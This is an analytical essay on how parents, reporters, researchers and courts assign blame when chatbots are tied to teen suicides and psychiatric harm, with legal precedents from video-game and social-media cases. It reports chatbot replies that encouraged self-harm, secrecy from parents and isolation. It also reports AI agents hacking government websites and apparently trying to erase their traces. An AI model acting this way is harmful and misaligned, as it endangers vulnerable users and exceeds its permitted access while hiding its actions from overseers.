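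| False friend | Raine describes an "illusion of intimacy" that displaced the family | Pretended affection, but not necessarily a wish to injure |
| Therapist | Garcia says characters posed as licensed psychotherapists | Deceit about the licence; otherwise a failure of care |
| Defective product | Doe compares the missing safeguards to missing seat belts | None |

Parents sometimes attribute harm to both the chatbot and its makers in a single statement. Garcia said that her son was groomed by chatbots "designed by an AI company to seem human", which describes the chatbots as predators and the company as their designer. Doe corrected herself mid-sentence, saying that "the chatbot, or really in my mind, the people programming it" had encouraged her son to mutilate himself. She used "they" for the next few sentences, saying that they turned him against the family's church and told him that killing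 his parents would be an understandable response to limits on screen time.

Her correction identifies someone a court can reach, but it also credits programmers with sentences that they probably never wrote.

These parents can accuse the chatbot in the strongest terms and still demand that Character.AI or OpenAI be held responsible, because they don't have to split a fixed total of blame as some participants in Joo's experiments did.

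### Testing the word "grooming"

Grooming usually means gaining a child's trust, isolating them and making secrecy seem normal, in order to abuse them. Parents justify the word by comparing the chatbot to a person. Garcia told senators that an adult who had sent Sewell the same sexual messages would be in prison, and in the BBC's *'A predator in your home'* she likens the chatbot to "a predator or a stranger in your home". When a psychologist objected that a chatbot "isn't real", Doe asked whether the matter would be more important if a person had done it, and the psychologist immediately said yes.

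Like Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story, this comparison changes only who performs the act. It is persuasive about the harm, since the child reads the same words whoever sends them, but less so about guilt, because an adult's guilt would depend partly on his state of mind.

Many of the messages in the logs would win a child's trust. Matthew Raine says that ChatGPT's replies recalled personal details, copied Adam's way of speaking and constantly validated him. In Doe's case, a character's messages described its own scars, as if sharing a secret, and added, "I wanted you to know because I love you a lot."

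**Isolation.** Messages to Doe's son said that his parents were "ruining your life". The evidence about Adam is harder to interpret. His father quotes a reply about Adam's brother, that "he's only met the version of you you let him see", followed by "Still your friend." Tuquero prints the preceding message, in which Adam wrote that his brother was "friends with what I show him", that ChatGPT knew more about him, and that ChatGPT was his only friend. Most of the reply repeated what Adam had written. That is sycophancy, and it could deepen a boy's isolation, but a human groomer would more likely have introduced the idea himself. Adam was also isolated for other reasons, including a move to online schooling.

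**Secrecy.** Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." When Doe's son suggested showing his scars to his parents, the chatbot answered, "Bro, that ain't the move." But *The New York Times* also found that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended that Adam tell someone how he felt, which a person intent on secrecy would be unlikely to do. Matthew Raine believes that a different answer to Adam's message about leaving a sign would have saved his son.

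Garcia and Doe both describe sexual messages to a minor, which is abuse in the ordinary sense. The Raines and Habib make no such claim in their public statements. When Matthew Raine says that ChatGPT groomed Adam "to take his own life", he extends the word "groomed" to a different harm. Hawley told the hearing that chatbots had "quite deliberately groomed" all three boys, but he asked only Garcia and Doe to confirm the sexual content.

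Winning a child's trust and keeping his secrets, as a favourite aunt might, is grooming only when it is done to prepare him for abuse. The logs alone do not establish that purpose. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association offered the senators an explanation that doesn't involve such a purpose. Some websites encourage young people to injure themselves and hide it from their parents, and developers train models on text from across the internet. On that account, people who wanted secrecy wrote the original text, and the program reproduced the pattern.

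Most of the witnesses looked to the company for the missing purpose. Asked why companies send children sexual messages, Garcia answered, "I believe it's for engagement." If she is right, the consequences differ from one family to another. Managers who allowed sexual conversation with minors because it kept the children online would have intended that conversation, since people intend the means they choose. That would be close to grooming in the full sense, with profit as the motive. The oral testimony included no record of such a decision at Character.AI. Hawley cited leaked Meta guidelines that called romantic or sensual conversation with a child acceptable, but acknowledged that Meta was a different company.

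A company seeking engagement would not aim at a user's suicide, because suicide ends the engagement. Adam's death would be a side effect of the company's aim, like Alice's car in the garage fire, and the charge would have to be that OpenAI knew of the danger or ignored it. Whether engagement was the aim is also disputed. A member of OpenAI's safety team told *The New York Times* that an earlier version of the chatbot gave a crisis hotline and otherwise did not engage. The employee said the company changed this because experts thought continued dialogue might offer better support and users found the cut-off jarring. An employee has an interest in saying so, but a company that cared only about time online would have little reason to train its model to recommend helplines at all.

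The word is still defensible because it helps parents and doctors recognise a pattern in which a child withdraws to his room, loses interest in his family and guards his phone at night. Doe's psychologist had no such category and so took the matter less seriously. The word also fits the experience of a child who thinks he has found his only friend.

One objection to the word "grooming" is that it gives a program a motive and draws attention away from the people who chose its persona, memory and safeguards. Parents and their lawyers often avoid the second problem by naming the company as well. Jain told reporters in 2024, according to Fortune, that "the platform itself is the predator". The implication of motive is harder to avoid. If the logs are as Garcia and Doe report, "grooming" fairly describes what their sons went through, but nobody has yet proved that anyone intended it. In Adam Raine's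 case, the word is closer to a metaphor.

### Blame directed at parents

A mother who calls a chatbot a predator can end up accusing herself, because parents are supposed to keep predators away from their children. "I wasn't able to keep this monster predator away," Garcia says in the Financial Times' *FT Tech Tonic* podcast. Doe told the senators that she kept asking, "what did we do wrong?" She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media. Furniss, a Texas mother, lists similar precautions in Grabien's *Texas Mother Breaks Down Describing AI Chatbot Telling Her Autistic Son* and concludes "that wasn't our fault".

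In the terms of Malle and colleagues' path model, these parents accept that they had an obligation to protect their children but deny that they had the capacity to do so. Doe says the app store rated Character.AI as suitable from age 12. Habib said of his family, "We were not worried." The Raines thought ChatGPT was a homework tool. Maria Raine, who is a therapist, is devastated that no system alerted her to the danger, *The New York Times* reports.

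Survey figures give this defence some support. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the hearing that three in four teenagers had used AI companions and that only 37 percent of parents knew their children were using AI. The first figure covers only companions and the second covers AI in general, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of parents' ignorance. The figures also don't measure how many people blame the parents.

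Most of the evidence that parents are blamed comes from people who reject that blame. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that technology companies tell families it would not have happened "if you were just better parents", which he compared to blaming a driver for defective brakes. He did not name a company that had said this to these families. In its published defence in the Raine case, OpenAI points to Adam himself, citing his earlier risk factors and his breach of its terms of use. Steven Clark, a legal analyst, came closer to addressing parents when he told ABC7 News that Garcia's case was a cautionary tale for them as well as for companies (*Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025).

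The logs contain accusations against parents, which both families later read. Doe's son received a message that his parents were "causing you to cut yourself". After Adam complained that his mother had not noticed an injury, ChatGPT's reply was that such a moment "feels like confirmation of your worst fears".

Some parents who want stricter rules still see a role for themselves. In OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025), the president of the National Parents Union says of guiding her son that "it's my job as his mom". Matthew Raine calls it "offensive" to shift responsibility for a dangerous product to parents, but he also lists the complete lack of parental controls among OpenAI's failures. OpenAI introduced such controls in September 2025, about seven months before Mathias Habib died. A company lawyer could now ask a family why it had not used them, and the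 family could answer with Raine's point that a *Washington Post* writer had bypassed them within minutes.

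## How news coverage makes the chatbot the actor

Few newspaper readers will see the chat logs that the parents read. They see a reporter's account, and the reporter has to choose a subject for each sentence. Readers take the subject of an active verb to be the one who acted. One headline about the Raine case contains the words "ChatGPT encouraged their son". The subject is a program, and the sentence is complete without any mention of OpenAI.

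Some verbs imply more of a mind than others. "Produced" implies none, since a printer can produce a page of text. "Said" and "told" present a program as a speaker, and "coached", "lied" and "covered up" also imply a purpose. Hedging the claim does not remove this implication. The headline about the Raines attributes the claim to the parents, so readers may doubt that the encouragement happened, but it still presents the chatbot as the one that would have done it. A chatbot cannot be sued, yet ABC7 News's headline on the ruling in Megan Garcia's case described a "lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot".

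According to a 2026 TechSpot headline, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian government system and "took three months to disclose it". An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks such as web research on its own. Taken literally, the headline means that the agent delayed the disclosure, but the delay was OpenAI's. Three rewritten versions of the headline show how the choice of subject affects who is blamed.

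| Who acts | Rewritten headline | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Rogue AI agent breaches Australian government system and keeps quiet for three months | The company disappears, and the program gains a motive |
| The company | OpenAI breaches Australian government system and keeps quiet for three months | The company gains a motive, as if managers had ordered the breach |
| Nobody | Australian government system breached; disclosure takes three months | Readers learn of the harm but not whom to blame |

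None of these fits the facts well, because the program carried out the breach and the company was responsible for disclosing it. A headline would need two subjects to make this clear, and headlines have little space.

### Seventy-one articles on thirty-six cases

The fullest study of how reporters describe psychiatric harm linked to chatbots is *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health* by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, three medical researchers in Quebec. They searched Google News in a private browsing window, combining words for chatbots with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization", and screened the first 100 results for each query. An article qualified if a recognised news outlet had published it in English or French since November 2022 and it described a specific case in which someone's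 mental health had worsened around the time of chatbot use. Of 214 articles, 71 qualified, covering 36 cases.

Two coders read each article and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded what each article contained without checking whether it was true. They had usable answers to the main questions from 61 articles.

| What the coders recorded | Number of articles, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Suicide 35; psychiatric hospitalisation 12; other harm 7; death other than suicide 3; suicide attempt 2; self-harm 1; hospitalisation followed by suicide 1 |
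| Main evidence | Chat logs or screenshots 34; family testimony 8; lawsuit or complaint 7; several sources 4; police or medical report 1; other or unknown 7 |
| Main cause named | The AI system's behaviour 45; the company or its design choices 8; mixed or unclear 6; failure by regulators or platforms 2 |
| Wording of the causal link | "Alleged" 33; "contributed to" 14; "caused" 5; "associated with" 2; unclear or implicit 7 |

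The 61 "cases" in the review's abstract are actually articles about 36 cases, so a death that ten outlets reported counts ten times. Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors concerned a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. This difference reflects which stories editors ran and doesn't measure how dangerous chatbots are for either group.

Reporters were fairly careful with their verbs, although Chung and colleagues had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence. Only five of the 71 articles used "caused", two of them relying mainly on family testimony and one on chat logs, and more than half used "alleged". Reporters were less careful about other explanations, which only four articles explicitly acknowledged. In 38 articles, the coders found no information about whether the person had a history of mental illness.

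Reporters were therefore cautious about saying the chatbot had caused the harm, but when they suggested a cause, it was usually the chatbot's behaviour. Articles that did so outnumbered those that mainly blamed the company by more than five to one. This ratio probably overstates how far the company escaped blame, because the coders chose only one main cause per article. A reporter could describe the chatbot's replies as the cause and still hold the company responsible for them, as Doe did when she corrected herself in the Senate. Of the 60 articles with data on calls for regulation, 51 included them, and regulating a chatbot means regulating the company that runs it.

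Lawyers also influenced the coverage. Of the 45 articles for which coders recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that a lawsuit gives journalists a ready-made story, identifiable parties and documents to quote, and that cases involving a death are more likely to lead to a lawsuit. If so, reporters may often use "alleged" for any claim in a complaint, regardless of how they judge the evidence.

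The coders classed 29 of the 71 headlines as alarmist, eight as moral panic and 16 as neutral. Only 18 articles gave readers a helpline or other crisis resource.

The search covered articles from November 2022 onward, but every article it found was published between September 16, 2025 and January 19, 2026, so the sample misses the 2024 coverage of Sewell Setzer's death. The reviewers attribute the cluster to a burst of media attention, though Google's ranking may also have favoured recent articles. Two-thirds of the articles came from American outlets. The figures cannot be used to estimate risk, because nobody knows how many people used chatbots without coming to harm, or how many cases of harm never reached the news.

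### Before and after ChatGPT

Reporters wrote about AI as something that thinks and speaks long before these deaths. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, excluding those behind a paywall.

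Their method comes from frame semantics, a branch of linguistics which holds that a word brings to mind a scene with set roles. "Warn" evokes a scene with a speaker and a topic, and "believe" evokes one with a thinker. The researchers used software to label the scenes and roles in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, then counted how often each scene appeared and how often AI filled a given role. They also read several hundred of the sentences.

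The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. Scenes of danger rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of the total, and the share of warnings tripled. Two annotators also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One identified AI as the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%.

The share of sentences that gave AI a human role fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, partly because of a fad in the summer of 2022, when image generators were new and news sites ran pictures of what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. Sentences about these pictures made up more than a fifth of the earlier sentences. After the launch, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became more common, so the typical human role shifted from thinker to speaker.

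Although the percentage fell, the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, which means that an ordinary reader of the news met them far more often. The count included only sentences in which the word "AI" filled the role, so it left out "ChatGPT said", pronouns and human names. When Ryazanov and colleagues looked at ChatGPT separately, most of its common roles involved communication. In more than a third of the sentences, the annotators disagreed about whether a machine was being treated as human. The annotator trained in computer science found fewer cases than the one trained in social science, which suggests that readers would disagree too.

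Other evidence suggests that human-like descriptions are the exception in news. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 articles, press releases, videos and posts about language models in health, dating from December 2022 to December 2024, and found that news articles mostly described the models as non-human. Most of the health coverage was positive and concerned uses such as diagnosis, so this finding does not contradict the review of psychiatric cases. It does suggest that reporters use the language of agency for particular stories, perhaps those with a conversation to quote.

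Zhou and colleagues also found that 74.9% of the news articles presented the technology through specific cases, while fewer than 3% explained that a language model generates its answers rather than looking them up. So a reader who learns what a chatbot "told" a teenager will rarely learn from the same article how it produced the words.

Most of this research concerns English-language outlets in the West. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models read 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, and stated the moral of each in a sentence and a few keywords. Among the AI stories, those from North America more often had morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while development, prosperity and cooperation were more common elsewhere.

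North American outlets were more negative about AI in general, however. An article about AI had an estimated 33.1% probability of being negative in North America, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. For the comparison articles, the North American figure was 40.8%. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to carry a cautionary moral about AI, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative sentiment.

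That adjustment may remove too much, since a story about the dangers of AI is bound to sound negative. The two language models also agreed only moderately on keywords, and the articles end in September 2024, before the coverage of most of the deaths discussed here. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that American headlines reflect how the rest of the world sees AI. "Greed" and "exploitation" are also vices of people and companies, so a negative story about AI may be about their conduct rather than the machine's.

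### Whether the wording changes minds

Critics of describing AI in human terms assume that it affects what readers believe. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 815 American adults. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, and answered again. Four groups read excerpts about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers edited these excerpts into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI.

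The questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's effect on society, and blame. To measure blame, the researchers described harmful incidents, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible.

They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of five in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all three measures of blame. It was inconclusive on the remaining measure, about whether AI will match human teachers.

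The human-like version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that make predictions. The plain version described them as "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions", which makes companies the ones who act. Even so, the evidence favoured no effect on how responsible participants thought the developer or the AI was.

Participants who read the warnings had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. They also described a chatbot in more human terms in a short writing task afterwards. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's content than to its wording.

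The result is weaker for blame than for the other questions. The warnings were included to show that a single reading could change answers at all, and they did not show this for blame. The evidence favoured no change in the rankings of the user and developer and was inconclusive for the AI. Opinions about blame may be stable, or a ranking of three parties may be too coarse to register a small shift. A participant could blame the AI considerably more and still rank it second.

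The participants also read general explanations of a technology and then judged unrelated incidents. A newspaper reader sees the human-like verb in the story of the harm itself, alongside a victim and quoted messages. Joo's experiment with the AI named Tony was closer to this, because the human details described the AI that had done the harm, and the AI's share of blame did rise slightly. Neither experiment made the comparison that matters most here, between a report that says "the chatbot coached him" and a report of the same death that says "the company's product displayed instructions".

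The effect of repeated exposure is the other open question. Hou and colleagues tested one session lasting well under an hour, and they acknowledge that effects could build up over time or matter across a large population even if they are small for each reader. Both are possible, but their data do not support either, and critics who want reporters to change their language on those grounds still need evidence.

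### The label "AI psychosis"

Reporters use "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis" for cases in which someone's delusions begin or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. It is natural to take either phrase to mean that the chatbot caused the psychosis, though neither contains a verb. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue against treating "AI psychosis" as a new diagnosis but accept that the phrase may be useful in public debate.

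Nielsen and Osler first object that the term covers too much. One academic definition includes any psychological or psychiatric symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. This would include an anxious person who sleeps badly. Such a person usually knows that something is wrong, whereas psychosis involves losing touch with shared reality. Nielsen and Osler list Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg among the best-known cases commonly given the label, but they mention delusions only in Soelberg's case.

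The subject of a delusion does not identify the illness. A person may believe that the neighbours are spying on him, or that a chatbot is divine, because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. Patients have had delusions about machines for at least two centuries. An account from 1810 describes James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

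The phrase "AI-induced psychosis" makes the causal claim explicit, and Nielsen and Osler compare it at its worst to speaking of "job loss psychosis". They argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, clinicians might expect far more cases, given how many people use chatbots. People who were already unwell may also seek out more intense conversations. It is still unknown whether a language model can cause lasting psychosis in someone with no history and no unusual risk factors.

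This is a good argument against the claim that chatbots are a common and sufficient cause. It is weaker against the claim that a chatbot made an existing illness worse, which Nielsen and Osler consider plausible. The second claim may be enough for a lawsuit, because California's substantial-factor test does not require a sole cause.

They also worry about stigma. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot, or picked up a false belief from one, may still be in touch with reality. If that person expects to be called psychotic, he may hide the relationship from the friends and doctors best placed to notice a real problem.

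Their case for keeping the term is political. Companies have released persuasive chatbots with little regulation, and a striking phrase makes people notice choices about tone, persona and memory that they would otherwise miss. Naming the AI as the cause then draws attention to the company. But Nielsen and Osler doubt that the pressure lasts long. By their account, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable after public criticism, users complained that it had become cold, and the company restored some of the friendliness within weeks.

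The source of the evidence is also a problem. Nielsen and Osler found no systematic research on the subject, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. One of the main academic surveys of such delusions drew its cases from the news. Only one of the 61 articles with usable data in Chung and colleagues' review relied mainly on a police or medical report. A psychiatrist who cites press coverage as a sign that the syndrome exists may therefore be citing the opinions of relatives and reporters.

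### "Rogue" agents

In the autumn of 2026 the argument over wording moved from chatbots to agents. Investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and elsewhere, apparently after starting on ordinary research tasks. iTnews' *OpenAI rogue agent activity wider-ranging than disclosed* (2026) used "rogue" without quotation marks. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) left the word out and attributed the claim to the prime minister. Moon's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* (2026) identifies the agent as the hacker in its headline and OpenAI as the hacker in its web address, while its summary refers to agents "going rogue".

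The gap between headline and text is clearest in The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP. "Covered up" implies that the agents meant to hide something and succeeded. The story opens with the milder claim that they "tried to erase traces" of their activity. Further down, Asymmetric Security, which wrote the report, says it could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate.

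The Straits Times also printed the firm's reservation under the photograph. The story contains evidence on the other side too. The agents had opened private accounts that concealed their searches and created temporary mailboxes, one of them set to delete itself after 48 hours. OpenAI had also acknowledged that in internal tests its models sometimes tried to erase their own activity logs. A person who did these things would look guilty, but a program might also use a temporary mailbox because it was the easiest kind to open.

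Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses "rogue" as an anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) argues that the word implies an agent independently decided to do something forbidden, but nothing known about the incidents shows that OpenAI had forbidden hacking. He thinks the word obscures OpenAI's failure to set limits and gives the company an excuse.

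Higgins is right that choosing a method is different from defying an order, but his evidence that there was no order is weak. He relies on a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a review of the agents' internet access, but the part Higgins quotes does not address restrictions. He also quotes a newspaper report that the systems turned to hacking when they struggled to collect data. If that is correct, nobody had told them to hack, and "rogue" is accurate in the limited sense that they did so on their own.

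It is also unclear whether the word protects the company. Each of the news headlines quoted here names OpenAI, if only as the agent's owner. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI heavily for choosing a crime, but in their basic story an outside user made the request. OpenAI had both built these agents and put them to work, so a reader who wanted to blame someone other than the machine would most obviously blame OpenAI. The company's own wording resembles the reporters'. In a post about a related incident, it wrote that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The sentence begins with "We", but it presents OpenAI only as sharing details and the agents as sending the data.

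## How video games and social media were blamed before chatbots

People blamed new media for corrupting the young long before chatbots existed. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), Justice Antonin Scalia lists cheap crime novels, films, radio dramas, comic books, television and song lyrics among the media blamed. He quotes a 1909 newspaper report that the police now worried more about the "moving picture machine" than about the dime novel.

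Video games and social media are the closest precedents for the chatbot cases, because families sued the companies behind both. The game companies won, and social media companies also had strong legal protection until lawyers changed the claims they brought against them.

| Question | Video games | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the accusers name? | The companies that made and sold the games, and sometimes the player | The companies that run the platforms |
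| What state of mind did they allege? | The makers knew, or should have known, that games could lead young people to kill | The companies designed their apps to hook children and hid the danger |
| What did courts do? | Dismissed the school-shooting suits before trial | Let thousands of suits continue; a Los Angeles jury awarded one user $6 million |
| What rules followed? | An industry rating system; the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on sales to minors | A settlement between Meta and most states; a California law on children's feeds |

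### Paducah and Columbine

On December 1, 1997, 14-year-old Michael Carneal shot eight students at Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky, killing three. Investigators found that he played *Doom*, *Quake* and other shooting games. He also owned *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a student dreams of killing his teacher and classmates, and had visited pornographic websites. The parents of the three girls he killed sued the companies behind the games, the film and the websites. They alleged that this material had "desensitized" Carneal to violence, according to *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky. They accused the companies of negligence and of selling defective products.

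The parents lost before trial. At that stage a court must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the judges assumed that the games had affected Carneal as the parents described. They still held that the companies owed the girls no duty of care.

The judges ruled mainly on the ground that the shooting was not foreseeable. They thought it "simply too far a leap" from shooting characters on a screen, which millions of people do, to shooting classmates, which a handful do. They conceded that this looked like a bare assertion, since an expert might well predict that "someone like Carneal is out there", so they added a policy reason. The law normally lets people assume that others will not commit crimes, and making a company pay for a murder would imply that the murderer was not entirely responsible for it. This treats responsibility as a fixed total, as in Joo's experiments, so any share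 assigned to a game company would reduce Carneal's.

The Sixth Circuit recognised that, as an exception, a defendant may have to guard against someone else's crime if he has a special relationship with the victim or gives a dangerous tool to a person he knows to be dangerous. But the game companies "had no idea Carneal even existed", and no court had counted ideas and images as tools of crime. The judges also said that Carneal's decision to shoot would probably have broken the chain of causation between the companies and the deaths, though they did not need to decide the point.

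The First Amendment's protection of free speech was a further obstacle. The parents objected to what the games and film communicated, not to the physical cartridges and cassettes, and the government can punish speech for provoking violence only if the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to succeed. The judges said that the companies "certainly did not 'intend'" any violence, and that gradual desensitisation over years was far from imminent. They did not formally decide the constitutional question but counted it as another reason to reject a duty of care. Intent therefore mattered even though the parents had sued for negligence, which does not require proof of it.

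The product claim also failed, because the judges did not consider the images on a video cassette a product for the purposes of strict liability. They said the cassette itself would be a product if it exploded and injured someone, and its maker would then be strictly liable.

The family of Dave Sanders, the teacher whom two students murdered at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, alleged that game makers knew copycat violence would result and that the games had trained the killers to point and shoot a gun effectively. In *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment, Inc.* (2002), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed the claims against the game and film companies that had asked for dismissal. The family had not alleged that the companies knew who the two students were, let alone that they were violent. The judge said that the companies might at most have speculated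 that a game could set off some disturbed person, and that a "speculative possibility" does not create a duty.

Both courts relied on earlier cases about suicide, which resemble chatbot suicide cases more than school shooting cases do. In 1990 the Sixth Circuit had rejected a claim by a mother whose son played *Dungeons & Dragons* and shot himself. The Colorado judge cited a 1988 California decision dismissing a claim over the song "Suicide Solution", after a listener killed himself. In both suicide cases, the court held that the makers could not have foreseen the death.

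### "Murder simulators"

Outside court, the accusers used more vivid language. Jack Thompson, a Florida lawyer who took part in the Paducah litigation, campaigned against games he called "murder simulators" (The Ringer, 2021). He later sued over the 2003 murders of two policemen and a dispatcher, all men, at a police station in Fayette, Alabama. Devin Moore, 18, had played *Grand Theft Auto* for months before he grabbed an officer's gun and shot them.

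In CBS News' *Can A Video Game Lead To Murder?*, Thompson says the game industry gave Moore "a cranial menu" that offered him the choice to kill the officers and escape in a police car. He accepts that Moore was responsible for the murders, but says the adults who made the games "in effect programmed" him and should be liable in civil court. Doug Lowenstein, the industry's representative, blames the killer, saying there is "something much more deeply wrong with the individual".

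Thompson attributes less of a mind to the machine than the chatbot parents do. A simulator is equipment, and a person who trains on it may already have been planning to kill. "Programmed" reverses the usual roles, making Moore the machine and the game designers the people who control it. Nobody in the broadcast suggests that *Grand Theft Auto* wanted the policemen dead, but one victim's brother asks what its makers wanted and why they would sell a game that makes shooting police officers seem acceptable.

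Another problem with Thompson's theory, which the interviewer raised, was that millions of young people played the same games and hurt nobody. David Walsh, a psychologist who had co-written a study linking violent games to aggression, replied that games act together with other risk factors. Moore had grown up between a broken home and several foster families. Walsh's reply makes the theory more plausible psychologically but less useful in court, because a company selling a game to millions cannot tell which buyers have had such a childhood.

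### The Supreme Court and the evidence

Congress held hearings on violent games in 1993, before the school shootings. The industry responded by creating a board that gives each game an age rating. According to The Ringer, the industry hoped to head off federal regulation, and the government accepted the ratings.

California went further in 2005 and banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2 in 2011. Justice Scalia, writing for five of the seven, said that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, so the state had to show that the restriction was necessary to solve an actual problem. California argued that games are different because the player takes part in the violence. Scalia answered that children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since at least 1969, and that good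 literature has always drawn readers in.

Scalia was also unimpressed by the science. Most of the studies showed only a correlation, and the effects were small. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert had admitted in another case that violent games had about the same effect as television violence, and that researchers had found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons. Scalia wrote that violent games might be a problem, but that ambiguous proof could not justify restricting speech.

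Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but he objected to the majority's reasoning and would have struck the law down for being too vague. He warned judges not to decide too quickly that an unfamiliar medium is just "some older thing with which we are familiar". A lawyer suing a chatbot company could use that warning, although only one other justice joined Alito's opinion.

Researchers continued to disagree about whether violent games are linked to aggression. A 2015 report by the American Psychological Association found a link, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* describes a later reanalysis that found no clear link. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) asked 1,004 British teenagers about their recent gaming and asked each one's carer how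 aggressive the teenager had been in the past month. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which kept them from choosing the method that gave the most striking result, and they found no association between playing violent games and aggression.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, combined 28 samples that followed about 21,000 young people over time. They found a correlation of 0.059 between playing aggressive games and aggressive behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about a third of one percent of the differences in aggression were associated with differences in gaming.

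Other psychologists read the research differently. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites experiments, long-term studies and reviews as evidence that violent games cause aggression, and argues that some studies will miss the effect because it is not large. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024) criticises the American Psychological Association for a 2020 statement that the evidence does not support a causal link with violent behaviour. It accepts that the statement is reasonable when read carefully, but argues that it confuses the public. The two sides are closer than they sound. Both describe a small average effect at most, and neither was measuring murder.

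### When people think of blaming a game

Although the evidence against games is weak, people think of them after some shootings and not others. Markey, Ivory and colleagues (2020), in *He does not look like video games made him do it*, suspected that race was part of the reason. Many Americans associate violent crime with racial minorities, so a white school shooter does not fit their stereotype, and they may look for something outside him to explain what he did.

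In one experiment, 169 people read an invented news story about a school shooting. They were more likely to blame video games when the shooter was white than when he was black. The researchers also examined 204,796 news stories about 204 mass shootings in the United States. Stories about school shootings were 8.35 times more likely to discuss video games if the shooter was white.

The news figure alone does not prove bias, because the real shootings differed in many ways, possibly including how much the killers played. The experiment supports the researchers' explanation because participants judged an invented crime. Together, the two studies suggest that people blame a medium partly because of what they expected of the person who used it.

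The same could happen with chatbots. A reporter might look harder for a technological explanation when a popular, high-achieving boy kills himself than when someone with a long psychiatric record does. This is a guess, since Markey and colleagues studied only shootings, but researchers could test it by varying the victim's background in a story about a chatbot.

### From harmful posts to harmful design

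Anyone who sued a social media company had to deal with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute that game companies never needed. It forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a stranger posts instructions for self-harm and a child follows them, the child's parents can blame the stranger, but they generally cannot sue the platform for carrying the post.

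In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, showed a way around this in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Two of the families argued that Snap had negligently designed a feature that encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the families' claim did not depend on anything another user had posted. Snap had built the filter itself, and a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Snap was at fault.

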